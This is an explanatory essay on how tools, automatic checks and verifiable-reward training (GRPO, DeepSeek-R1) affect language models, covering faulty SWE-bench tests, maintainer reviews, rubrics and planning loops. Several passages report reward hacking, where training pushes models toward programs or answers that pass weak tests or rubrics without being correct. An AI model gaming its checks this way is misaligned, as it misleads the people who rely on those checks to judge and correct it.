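The written call did better on all three tests. A calculation is short and a model can write it down exactly, so sending it through activations gains little. The hidden channel also made the model worse at ordinary school problems, probably because it disturbed reasoning that already worked. The hidden channel outperformed written messages when the tool was a logic solver, which needs many facts about a puzzle, while a calculator needs only one expression. The IGC's gates might disturb the model less, so these results don't show whether written calls would also beat the IGC.

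Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*, 2026) removed the calculator and trained a model to do long multiplication on a digital sheet of paper. An ordinary program gives the model three cells of the sheet at a time. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the program writes them down and moves on. The model receives no other input, so it can encounter only 2,446 different views. Mohsenvand tested all of them and proved that a model that handles every view correctly makes no mistakes on numbers of any length, as long as the surrounding program is correct. No finite set of tests can guarantee this for a model that also reads its earlier steps, as in a chain of thought.

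The model has only 0.8 billion parameters and learned the procedures through a small add-on. Without the add-on, it got 12 of the 2,446 views right. The method is slow, since multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 on a laptop takes 56 steps of about a tenth of a second each. The result shows that a network can calculate exactly, but a calculator is much more practical for everyday use.

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that can itself run arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

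Mohsenvand also gave ten other language models 220 problems, which were additions with up to 1,000 digits and multiplications with up to 20. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every multiplication right, and their only mistakes were on additions with 300 or 1,000 digits. Leading models can therefore work out 324 × 87,332 reliably in writing. A calculator is still faster and protects against occasional slips, but these models no longer need one to get a calculation of this size right.

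### What tools put within reach

Reinforcement learning on text has difficulty reaching answers that the base model hardly ever produces. Lin and Xu present two theorems to show that tools ease this limit.

Their first theorem counts an answer as reachable if the model produces it with at least some small probability ε. It states that, for some problems and some choice of ε, a model with a tool can reach everything the same model can reach without it, and more besides. The proof uses a random function, H, which gives each input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose a problem requires H(x), and only the tool can compute it. A model without the tool has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the model with the tool produces a particular correct solution with probability p, the model without it does so with probability

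p · 2⁻ᵐ.

For p = 0.5 and m = 20, this is about one in two million. A long enough string makes it as small as you like, so there is always an ε that separates the two models.

The other half of the proof, which says that a model loses nothing by having a tool, is weaker. Lin and Xu argue that the model can always ignore the tool. But a model that uses the tool half the time produces each text-only solution half as often, which may push the probability of some of those solutions below ε. The claim therefore holds for what a model with a tool could be trained to do, but not for every model with a tool.

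The random function also has little to do with arithmetic. A model can work out 324 × 87,332 by writing out the steps, but nobody can work out the value of a random function by reasoning. The theorem applies better to a tool that provides missing information, such as a search engine, than to a calculator.

The second theorem is more relevant because it covers calculations a model could do in writing if it had enough space. Lin and Xu group solutions by the method they use. A method is feasible within a token budget if the model can produce at least one version of it that fits, counting the prompt, the model's writing and everything sent to or from the tool. They argue that for any budget, some problems are large enough that a method fits as a program but not as written steps.

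Suppose the task is to check every number from 1 to 10 million. A program needs only a few dozen tokens, because a loop over 10 million numbers is as short as a loop over ten. A model that writes out each check uses at least one token per number, so it would run out of tokens long before the end if it were limited to 16,384, the most Lin and Xu allowed in their experiments.

Lin and Xu treat the work of using the program as constant. This isn't quite right for multiplication, because the model has to write out the numbers and read the result, about 400 digits in total for two 100-digit numbers. Long multiplication requires 10,000 single-digit products, so using the program is still far less work.

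The researchers tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with a text-only model on problems from two years of the AIME competition and on 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

| Test | One attempt: text only, with Python | 256 attempts: text only, with Python |
|---|---|---|
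| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 78.3% | 90.0%, 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8%, 68.4% | 86.7%, 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 35.9%, 51.3% | 68.4%, 82.0% |

When Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on text, the base models caught up when given enough attempts. Here, the model with Python stayed ahead throughout. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the Python model's lead at 256 attempts is two problems in one year and three in the other. The Omni-MATH result is more convincing, because the model with Python solved about 79 problems that the text-only model never did, and failed on about nine that the text-only model solved.

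Python helped even where calculation seemed unimportant. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how well a standard algorithm could solve each Omni-MATH problem. On the problems rated lowest, Python raised pass@256 by about 9 percentage points. One geometry problem asked how many pairs of whole numbers up to 100 would allow a certain kind of polygon to fit in a circle. The tested model turned the geometry into an equation and wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs. The benefit came from this systematic search, for which a pocket calculator would have been little help.

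Lin and Xu mention reinforcement learning only for the model with Python, so part of its lead may come from that training. Bai and colleagues separated the two effects by testing a model before and after reinforcement learning, with and without code. Given many attempts at each problem, the model with code but no reinforcement learning solved the most. The code interpreter extended the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning, as in the text-only experiments, mainly raised its chance of success on a single attempt.

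### Getting a model to use its tools

The theorems show which solutions a model with a tool could produce, but not whether it will use the tool. In an experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a small Gemma-3 model had access to a calculator but at first never called it. With rewritten instructions, it used the calculator in 12.2% of its answers.

Larger models can also underuse code. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, used code on only about half of 100 problems when asked to. Adding a sentence about using Python to the start of its chain of thought raised this to 90%. The model also tended to begin long calculations in text before turning to code, and then to recheck Python's results the same way.

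Li and colleagues corrected these habits in solutions to 30 problems, inserting reminders to use Python and to trust its arithmetic. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the edited solutions. The fine-tuned model used about 30% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks hardly changed, from 77.5% to 77.8%.

Lin and Xu got a similar result when they rewarded earlier use of code. On average, the first program moved from about 4,000 tokens into the answer to about 1,000, and the number of programs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy stayed about the same. Their original model sometimes used no code, but it had probably already used code in most cases where it made a difference.

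### Scores with and without tools

Developers often report results both with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, according to DeepSeek's model card as quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the benchmark, lists scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

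These gains of 17 and 8 points are large, but they don't show how much calculation helps, because Claude could also search the web and read pages, and DeepSeek's model card doesn't specify the tools. On a test of specialist knowledge, looking up a fact may matter more than computing a number. A model with web access might also find the exam's answers online. To guard against this, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts, and marked any confirmed case of copying as wrong.

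### The right answer to the wrong calculation

The main objection to relying on a calculator is that it doesn't check whether the model has entered the right calculation. Suppose a warehouse has 87,332 crates, of which four are empty and the rest hold 324 screws each. A model that overlooks the empty crates will enter 324 × 87,332 and get the correct product, but the warehouse has 1,296 fewer screws than that.

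A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a language model sets up a fraction s of problems correctly, and would do the arithmetic correctly with probability a if it had no calculator. If it calls an exact calculator a fraction t of the time, and these things are independent, its accuracy is

s · (t + (1 − t) · a).

Suppose a model sets up a fraction s of problems correctly, can do a fraction a of the arithmetic alone, and uses a calculator on a fraction t of problems. Its accuracy without the calculator would be s · a, so the calculator adds s · t · (1 − a). If the model sets up 93% of problems correctly and always uses the calculator, its accuracy is 93%. Without the calculator, its accuracy would be 20% if it could do 22% of the arithmetic alone, and 92% if it could do 99%. The calculator does not fix the 7% of problems that the model sets up wrongly.

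The results from Flamant and colleagues fit this pattern. Written calls didn't help on ordinary GSM8K problems, where the arithmetic is easy. They more than doubled accuracy on the version with decimals, but the model still got about two-thirds of those problems wrong.

Mohsenvand measured set-up errors more directly. After the small model was trained to use the sheet in conversation, it wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems, compared with 3.3% of equations and 1.7% of expressions in ordinary sentences. The problems came from unfamiliar templates, but they were synthetic, so the rate may be higher on real questions.

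The training lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 49.1% on GSM8K problems that Mohsenvand hadn't used during development. Accuracy fell both on problems where the model used the sheet and on those where it didn't, so the training seems to have weakened the model's reasoning in general.

Harder problems leave more room for set-up errors. Bai and colleagues examined 960 of their trained model's answers to AIME problems, of which 615 were wrong. In 36.0% of the wrong answers, all the code ran without an error message. They attribute these failures to programs that ran but had faulty logic, though a model can also misread a correct result. By their figures, an answer was right about 49% of the time when all its code ran, and about 26% of the time when some of it failed. Running without errors is therefore a good sign, but it doesn't prove that a program solves the right problem.

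An error message can be useful because it prompts the model to recheck its work, whereas a plausible number may lead it to stop. Bai and colleagues also found that code hardly helped with geometry. The hard part there is often working out how the points and lines relate, and a program built on the wrong relationships gives a precise but wrong answer.

A short call makes some set-up errors easier to spot. A labeller who couldn't multiply 324 by 87,332 in their head can still compare the numbers in the call with those in the question and notice that the call should have subtracted four crates. Longer programs are much harder to check. In the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, evaluators often accepted wrong programs even though they could run them.

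## Do automatic checks remove the ceiling?

A calculator can help a language model answer questions, or it can be used to check the model's answers during training. If a model uses the calculator as a tool to find 324 × 87,332, it gets the product, 28,295,568, from the calculator while answering. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the benefit disappears when the calculator is removed. When the calculator is used only as a check during training, the model works out the product itself, and a script gives it a reward of 1 if its answer matches the calculator's and 0 if it doesn't. Training on these rewards changes the weights, so the model keeps what it learned after the calculator is removed.

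A program does the labeller's job only when it judges the model's answers. A model that can call a calculator but gets its rewards from people's comparisons is still limited by the judgement ceiling. Developers often use programs as tools and as judges at once. For instance, Bai, Min and colleagues let their model run Python while it worked on a problem, and rewarded it for reaching the correct final answer.

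### One update, step by step

Training on automatic checks also goes by the name RLVR, for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek did it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler and cheaper alternative to PPO. In the version that DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same question.
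2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage means a stronger push, up to a cap on how far one update can go.

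Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other numbers of right answers.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
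|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of such groups contain a right answer.

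A reward model fitted to people's choices would give eight wrong answers different scores, and training would push the language model toward whichever answer looked best. If an automatic checker fails all eight, training doesn't change the language model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the result that made this method standard. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. It instructed the model only to reason and then answer, with each part in its own marked section. A script compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones, and a checker ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek gave equal weight to the rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the format.

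The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, the American mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for the people who entered the competition. (Early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% for single attempts.)

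The model's answers grew longer throughout training, and it checked its own steps more often. DeepSeek first limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens, then doubled the limit after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, and accuracy jumped. Part of the gain therefore came from learning to use more written computation. The pass@k comparisons don't show how much of the rest the base model could already achieve.

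Automatic checks do remove the judgement ceiling on questions whose answers are known. No labeller compared any of these mathematical answers, so the first step of the ceiling argument, that everything the model learns about quality comes from a score fitted to labellers' choices, doesn't apply. People still chose the problems and supplied the correct answers, but the model can learn from a problem even if the person who supplied it could never follow 30,000 tokens of algebra.

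Automatic checks also cover only the final answer. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For its finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on several thousand examples of more readable reasoning. It also added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

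### Back to reward models

In *What is RLVR?*, a reference book on the method, Kyars calls writing extremely unverifiable. DeepSeek had no automatic checker for writing, so it included reward models in the last stage of R1's training. To get training data for the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, ending up with 66,000 pairs. It trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe.

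Shuffling and balancing correct for two known biases, toward the first answer and toward the longer one, but they can't correct a misconception in the judging model. DeepSeek used these rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training with them risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without getting better. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models for mathematics and programming.

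The range of tasks with a checker has grown greatly since then. Lambert estimates that about a million training environments are in current use, each consisting of a task and the software needed to attempt and score it. Many involve long sequences of actions rather than a single answer. Building them takes work, and somebody has to decide what counts as success in each.

### Tests that reject correct code

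Programming looks ideal for automatic checks because anyone can run the code. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects, is a good test of how reliable such checks are. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code from before the repair. It doesn't see the tests, some of which check the repair while others check that everything else still works. Expert engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers on each, to remove unfair ones.

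OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had made three.

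The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of all 500, which is still a lot for a collection that experts had already cleaned.

Developers who reward models for passing tests like those in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark face the same errors. The harm depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and the tests reject two of those at random. The two that pass get an advantage of +2.65, and the two rejected get −0.38, the same as the wrong attempts. On average, a right attempt still gets +1.13, so training moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly.

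A test that requires the name get_annotation makes a different kind of error, because it rejects sound repairs that don't use that name. Usually every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. If one attempt does use the name, training reinforces the name and makes all the sound repairs without it less likely.

Models may also have memorized such names from their training text. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's chain of thought included the recalled detail that the project had added it around version 4.1. Passing a test this way is weak evidence of skill, and rewarding it would reinforce the model's memory of old release notes.

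### Passing a weak check

A test that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous than one that rejects right ones, because training pushes the model toward whatever passes. In a programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, rewarding a model for passing two easy tests made its programs more convincing but hardly more often correct.

GRPO gives a correct program and a faulty one the same advantage if both pass the tests. The kind the model produces more often therefore earns more reward in total, and on hard problems that is usually the faulty kind. Something similar happens when a model learns to convince labellers, but developers can repair a test once they notice the problem, and the repaired test isn't affected by fatigue or time pressure.

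Andrej Karpathy, who used the example of AlphaGo to argue for rewards based on real outcomes, later had doubts about those rewards too. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he considered reward functions unreliable and easy to game. He still expected reinforcement learning to keep growing because he thought it was better than imitating people's answers.

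### What a maintainer would accept

Code that passes every test legitimately may still be code that nobody wants. An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

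The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes over style or a project's conventions. Others broke different code or didn't fix the original fault, and the tests had missed these errors.

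METR doesn't take this as a fixed limit on what the models could do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise a change after a review, and better instructions might have dealt with many complaints about style. The reviewers also lacked their usual automated checks. The study still establishes that a reward for passing these tests would have treated good and bad changes alike about half the time.

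METR found far fewer errors in the other direction, where tests reject a valid change. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because METR counted a change as valid only if a maintainer would accept it, which is a higher standard than working code, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

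The software company Cognition has built a benchmark around the maintainer's standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June. It combines hidden tests with a rubric, or list of marking criteria, written by one of the project's maintainers. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard with new tasks that need larger changes and come with 43% more blocking criteria. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. The other criteria contribute to a weighted total.

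Many of the criteria cover things the instructions leave out. For example, the instructions may point to a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug. A thorough programmer would fix both, but a test written for the reported bug would pass even if the second bug remained.

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Both had scored about ten points higher on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. The other six models dropped by 19 to 27 points, to between 17.7% and 28.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These percentages are averages of marks, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes. But the leading models still fall well short of what maintainers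 ask for, even in the field where automatic checks are easiest to write.

### One bit per attempt

Even a perfect checker gives the model very little to learn from, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure.

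Ordinary text prediction gives the model something to learn at every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes some 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that it still gains about 3 bits per token. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem may run to more than 10,000 tokens before the model receives a verdict of right or wrong. That verdict carries at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. An attempt at a long software task may take a million tokens, which reduces the gain to less than a millionth of a bit per token.

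These totals are small. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts altogether. Leaving aside the format reward, the checkers' verdicts therefore contained at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte, which is often less than a single photograph. Yet training on them raised the model's AIME score by 62 points, which suggests that the verdicts mostly selected among things the base model could already do.

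Ord himself gives some reasons for caution. One bit per verdict and 16 bits per token are both upper limits, so the real gap could be smaller. Bits also differ in value. Whether a program works is always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website rarely is. Developers can also give partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

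Text prediction taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out. His main conclusion is that reinforcement learning will probably produce deep skill in the areas developers train on, with less improvement elsewhere. As a precedent, he cites DeepMind's programs for Atari games, where training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

In the year after Ord wrote, developers responded mainly by using more computation. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as much processor time as its pre-training. For Beam, which Reflection AI introduced in October 2026, reinforcement learning took more than 1.7 times as much as pre-training. Much of this time goes to generating attempts, which is consistent with Ord's argument. The increase shows that developers still find the method worthwhile, but not whether the skills carry over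 to other areas.

A person's choice between two answers also conveys at most one bit, so the argument is no reason to prefer labellers to automatic checks. A written correction conveys far more, if the person can write one.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Because a model learns so little from each attempt, training needs a great many of them. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) concludes that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it at the same time, from the same starting point and at little cost. Karpathy had listed much the same conditions in November 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025): one has to be able to reset the task, attempt it many times and reward the result.

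Patel's example is using a computer for everyday tasks, such as ordering a product from a shop's website. It is easy to check whether the right item was ordered. Even so, he wrote in June 2026, models were improving at these tasks much more slowly than at programming. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies going through its checkout.

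Patel mentions two other explanations for the slow progress. Pre-training data contains less visual material of high quality, and an hour of video takes up about as much room as a million tokens of text. One way around the obstacle, he writes, is to build imitations of common websites and programs and let models practise on them. This was slow, expensive work when he wrote, but models that program well could do much of it.

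No such simulation exists for winning a court case, running an election campaign or building a company. The outcome may take years, the other people involved react to what the model does, and nobody can rerun the election to find out which decision won it. These tasks are therefore almost useless for this kind of training, even though their results are indisputable. The judgement ceiling isn't the obstacle, since no labeller needs to decide who won.

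According to Patel, AI companies reply that models don't need to practise everything. If they train on millions of tasks in thousands of varied environments, they may acquire general habits, such as making plans and recovering from mistakes, that also work in a court case. A model is also trained once and then used billions of times, so inefficient training may not matter much if the finished model learns quickly from what it reads during a task. Patel calls this an open empirical question and is doubtful, but his evidence is thin. He relies partly on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones, and he admits he may be reading too much into it.

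Patel also sees an advantage in learning so few bits. Reinforcement learning changes a model only as far as the outcome requires, so it is less likely than imitation to overwrite other things the model knows. That would help with the approach he favours, in which models keep learning from their work for users. He imagines a model working with someone for a week and then getting a thumbs up or thumbs down from that person. This feedback again relies on human judgment, with the weaknesses that OpenAI discovered when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval.

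### Rubrics written by experts

For work that no program can grade, such as a legal memo or the design of an experiment, developers can ask experts to write a rubric for each task. A language model then checks each attempt against the criteria, and the weighted total serves as the reward. Suppose citing the governing statute is a blocking criterion for a memo, and other qualities can earn up to ten points. A memo that earns six of those points scores 60% if it cites the statute and zero if it doesn't.

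Rubrics move human judgement earlier. The expert decides in advance what matters and how much, instead of reading the answers. Answers get no credit for anything the expert didn't think of, even a better approach than the one they had in mind. Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement applies in full, because the expert fixes the criteria before seeing what any attempt leads to.

A rubric can still be much better than a quick comparison, since an expert can spend days writing it and then use it to grade any number of attempts. FrontierCode 2.0 is the most careful example. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. Reviewers and automated audits then looked for mistakes. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differed from the change the project had merged, and the checks often revealed subtle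 faults in the merged code. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. With enough time and help, these experts could set a higher standard than their projects had applied in practice.

Yang, Chen and colleagues found a less encouraging result with practising lawyers, who identified the better document less often when they used experts' checklists than when they compared two documents directly. Splitting the judgement into criteria seems to have left out something the lawyers could see in the document as a whole. This may be less of a problem for programming rubrics, because a program can check many of the criteria, such as whether the same bug remains in nearby code.

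Both projects used rubrics to evaluate finished work. Training against a rubric is a harder test of it, because training would push the model toward answers that meet the criteria without being good, as it does with any other reward. A criterion such as "discusses the main counterargument" is easy to satisfy badly, and the grader has to notice when that happens. If the grader is a language model, its errors of judgement become part of the reward.

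The other obstacle is labor. If each rubric takes 40 hours to write, rubrics for a million environments would take 40 million hours, or about 20,000 people working full time for a year. Developers can have language models draft the criteria instead, but a draft will omit whatever the model tends to overlook, and an expert has to know the subject well to notice what is missing.

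## Does reasoning need a module of its own?

Developers can keep an automatic checker running after training to vet each answer before anyone uses it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that planning requires something like this. Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. They want the language model to propose plans and a separate program, with exact rules for what each action requires and changes, to decide whether the plans work.

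They give three reasons. First, a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, while a hard problem can take any amount. A chain of thought weakens this point, because it lets the model compute for longer. Second, GPT-4's success depended on familiar words. In Blocksworld, a standard test that involves rearranging stacks of blocks, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems, but only one after the researchers renamed the actions, so that "pick up" became "attack". Renaming makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, so they concluded that GPT-4 was mostly recalling plans it had seen. Third, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it criticised its own answers to a graph-colouring puzzle, it did worse than when it answered once, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring.

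### One problem through the loop

Kambhampati and colleagues call their design LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a plan.
2. A set of critics checks the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, for instance whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models themselves.
3. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller turns the objections into a new prompt.
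4. The model tries again, until every hard critic accepts a plan or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

People write the rules for each kind of problem, with a language model's help if they like. They take no part in solving individual problems, because the plans might then come from their hints.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the same group (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), includes an exchange between GPT-4 and VAL, a program that checks plans. Four blocks stand in one tower, with yellow on red, red on orange, and orange on blue. The goal is to have red on yellow and yellow on blue. GPT-4 may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

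| Plan | What GPT-4 proposed | Why VAL rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift red first | Red has a block on it |
| 2 | Take the tower apart, put orange on red, then pick up red | Red has a block on it |
| 3 | The same, but lift red off orange | Red has a block on it and isn't on orange |
| 4 | Spread out all four blocks, put red on yellow, then pick up yellow | Yellow has a block on it |
| 5 | Spread them out, put blue on yellow, then pick up yellow | Yellow has a block on it |
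| 6 | Put red on yellow again, then pick up yellow | Yellow has a block on it |
| 7 | Put red on orange, then yellow on red | Every move is legal, but neither goal is met |

The fourth plan was nearly right. GPT-4 only had to put yellow on blue before putting red on yellow. VAL's message included the condition that failed but not how to fix it, and the next two plans failed at the same step.

The loop is sound, which means that any plan it releases obeys the rules VAL was given. It isn't complete, because it can't release a correct plan that the model never writes. The base model therefore limits this system too, even though VAL checks the plans without error.

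The researchers tried the loop on 50 problems from each of three tests, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 had failed all of these problems at first. Logistics is about moving packages by truck and plane, and Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the actions renamed. The last column assumes that each set of 50 problems was typical of GPT-4's failures.

| Test | Solved by GPT-4 alone | Failures repaired in the loop | Implied total |
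|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 41 of 50 | 88% |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 | 74% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 5 of 50 | 14% |

Kambhampati and colleagues understate the first result when they describe it as an improvement to 82%, because the 82% covers only problems that GPT-4 had already got wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much the content of the feedback helped, because GPT-4 also got up to 15 more tries. On Mystery Blocksworld, neither the feedback nor the extra tries helped much.

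In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) ran the loop for ten rounds on scheduling tasks. GPT-4o's success rose from 3.4% to 40% on planning trips between cities, and from 8.3% to 23.9% on Travel Planner, which asks for full itineraries within a budget. The critics came from the benchmarks' own grading code, which wouldn't be available when planning a real trip, yet the loop still failed on about three-quarters of the itineraries. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote versions of the critics, which worked as well as the originals after small corrections.

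### Handing the problem to a solver

A more radical approach gives the language model no reasoning to do. The model translates the problem into a formal language, and a solver works out the answer, much as a calculator does in MRKL. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) did this for logic puzzles, with a different solver for each of four kinds of problem.

One of their examples concerns a viewer called Karen. She binge-watches any Netflix show that is popular, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show that she hasn't downloaded. Is it popular? GPT-4 turned each sentence into a formula, such as

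∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x)),

which means that for every x, if x is a Netflix show and x is popular, then Karen binge-watches x. From the formulas, a theorem prover can deduce that Karen didn't binge-watch *Black Mirror*, since she didn't download it, and that it therefore isn't popular.

If the translation is correct, the solver gets the right answer however many steps the deduction takes. With GPT-4, the method beat a written chain of thought on four of five tests. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.9% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, and from 35.1% to 43.0% on questions from the American law school admission test. On the fifth test, made of simple artificial deductions, GPT-4 was right 98.8% of the time with a chain of thought and 83.2% with the solver.

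Translation was the weak point. Only 79.9% of GPT-4's translations of FOLIO problems ran, and 32.6% of its translations of the law school questions did. When a translation didn't run, the system used chain-of-thought reasoning instead, so most of the answers to the law school questions didn't come from the solver.

Translations that run can also be wrong. On FOLIO, the solver's answer was correct for 80.4% of the translations that ran, so for about 16% of all problems it gave a wrong answer with no error message. In one puzzle, GPT-4 reversed a constraint by confusing "above" with "below". In another, it represented the eastern wild turkey in a way that didn't connect with the other formulas. Pan and colleagues let GPT-4 revise its formulas in response to error messages, which raised the share of FOLIO translations that ran to 85.8%. Accuracy on those that ran fell slightly, to 79.9%, because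 error messages only identify syntax errors, and a formula can have valid syntax even when GPT-4 has misread the sentence.

*LINC* (2023) tested a similar combination of a language model and a theorem prover and found gains in nearly every setting. The combination's mistakes differed greatly from those of chain-of-thought reasoning, so the two methods might correct each other.

### The case for training it in

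The opposing view is that a model can learn to reason in a chain of thought, and that separate components will help only until it does. Richard Sutton made the general argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go and speech recognition kept building human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but methods based on search and learning overtook those programs as computers became faster.

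The lesson is hard to apply to planners because a planner is itself a general search program. The human knowledge is in the rules that people must write for each new kind of problem. A language model that reasons in ordinary words can work without those rules.

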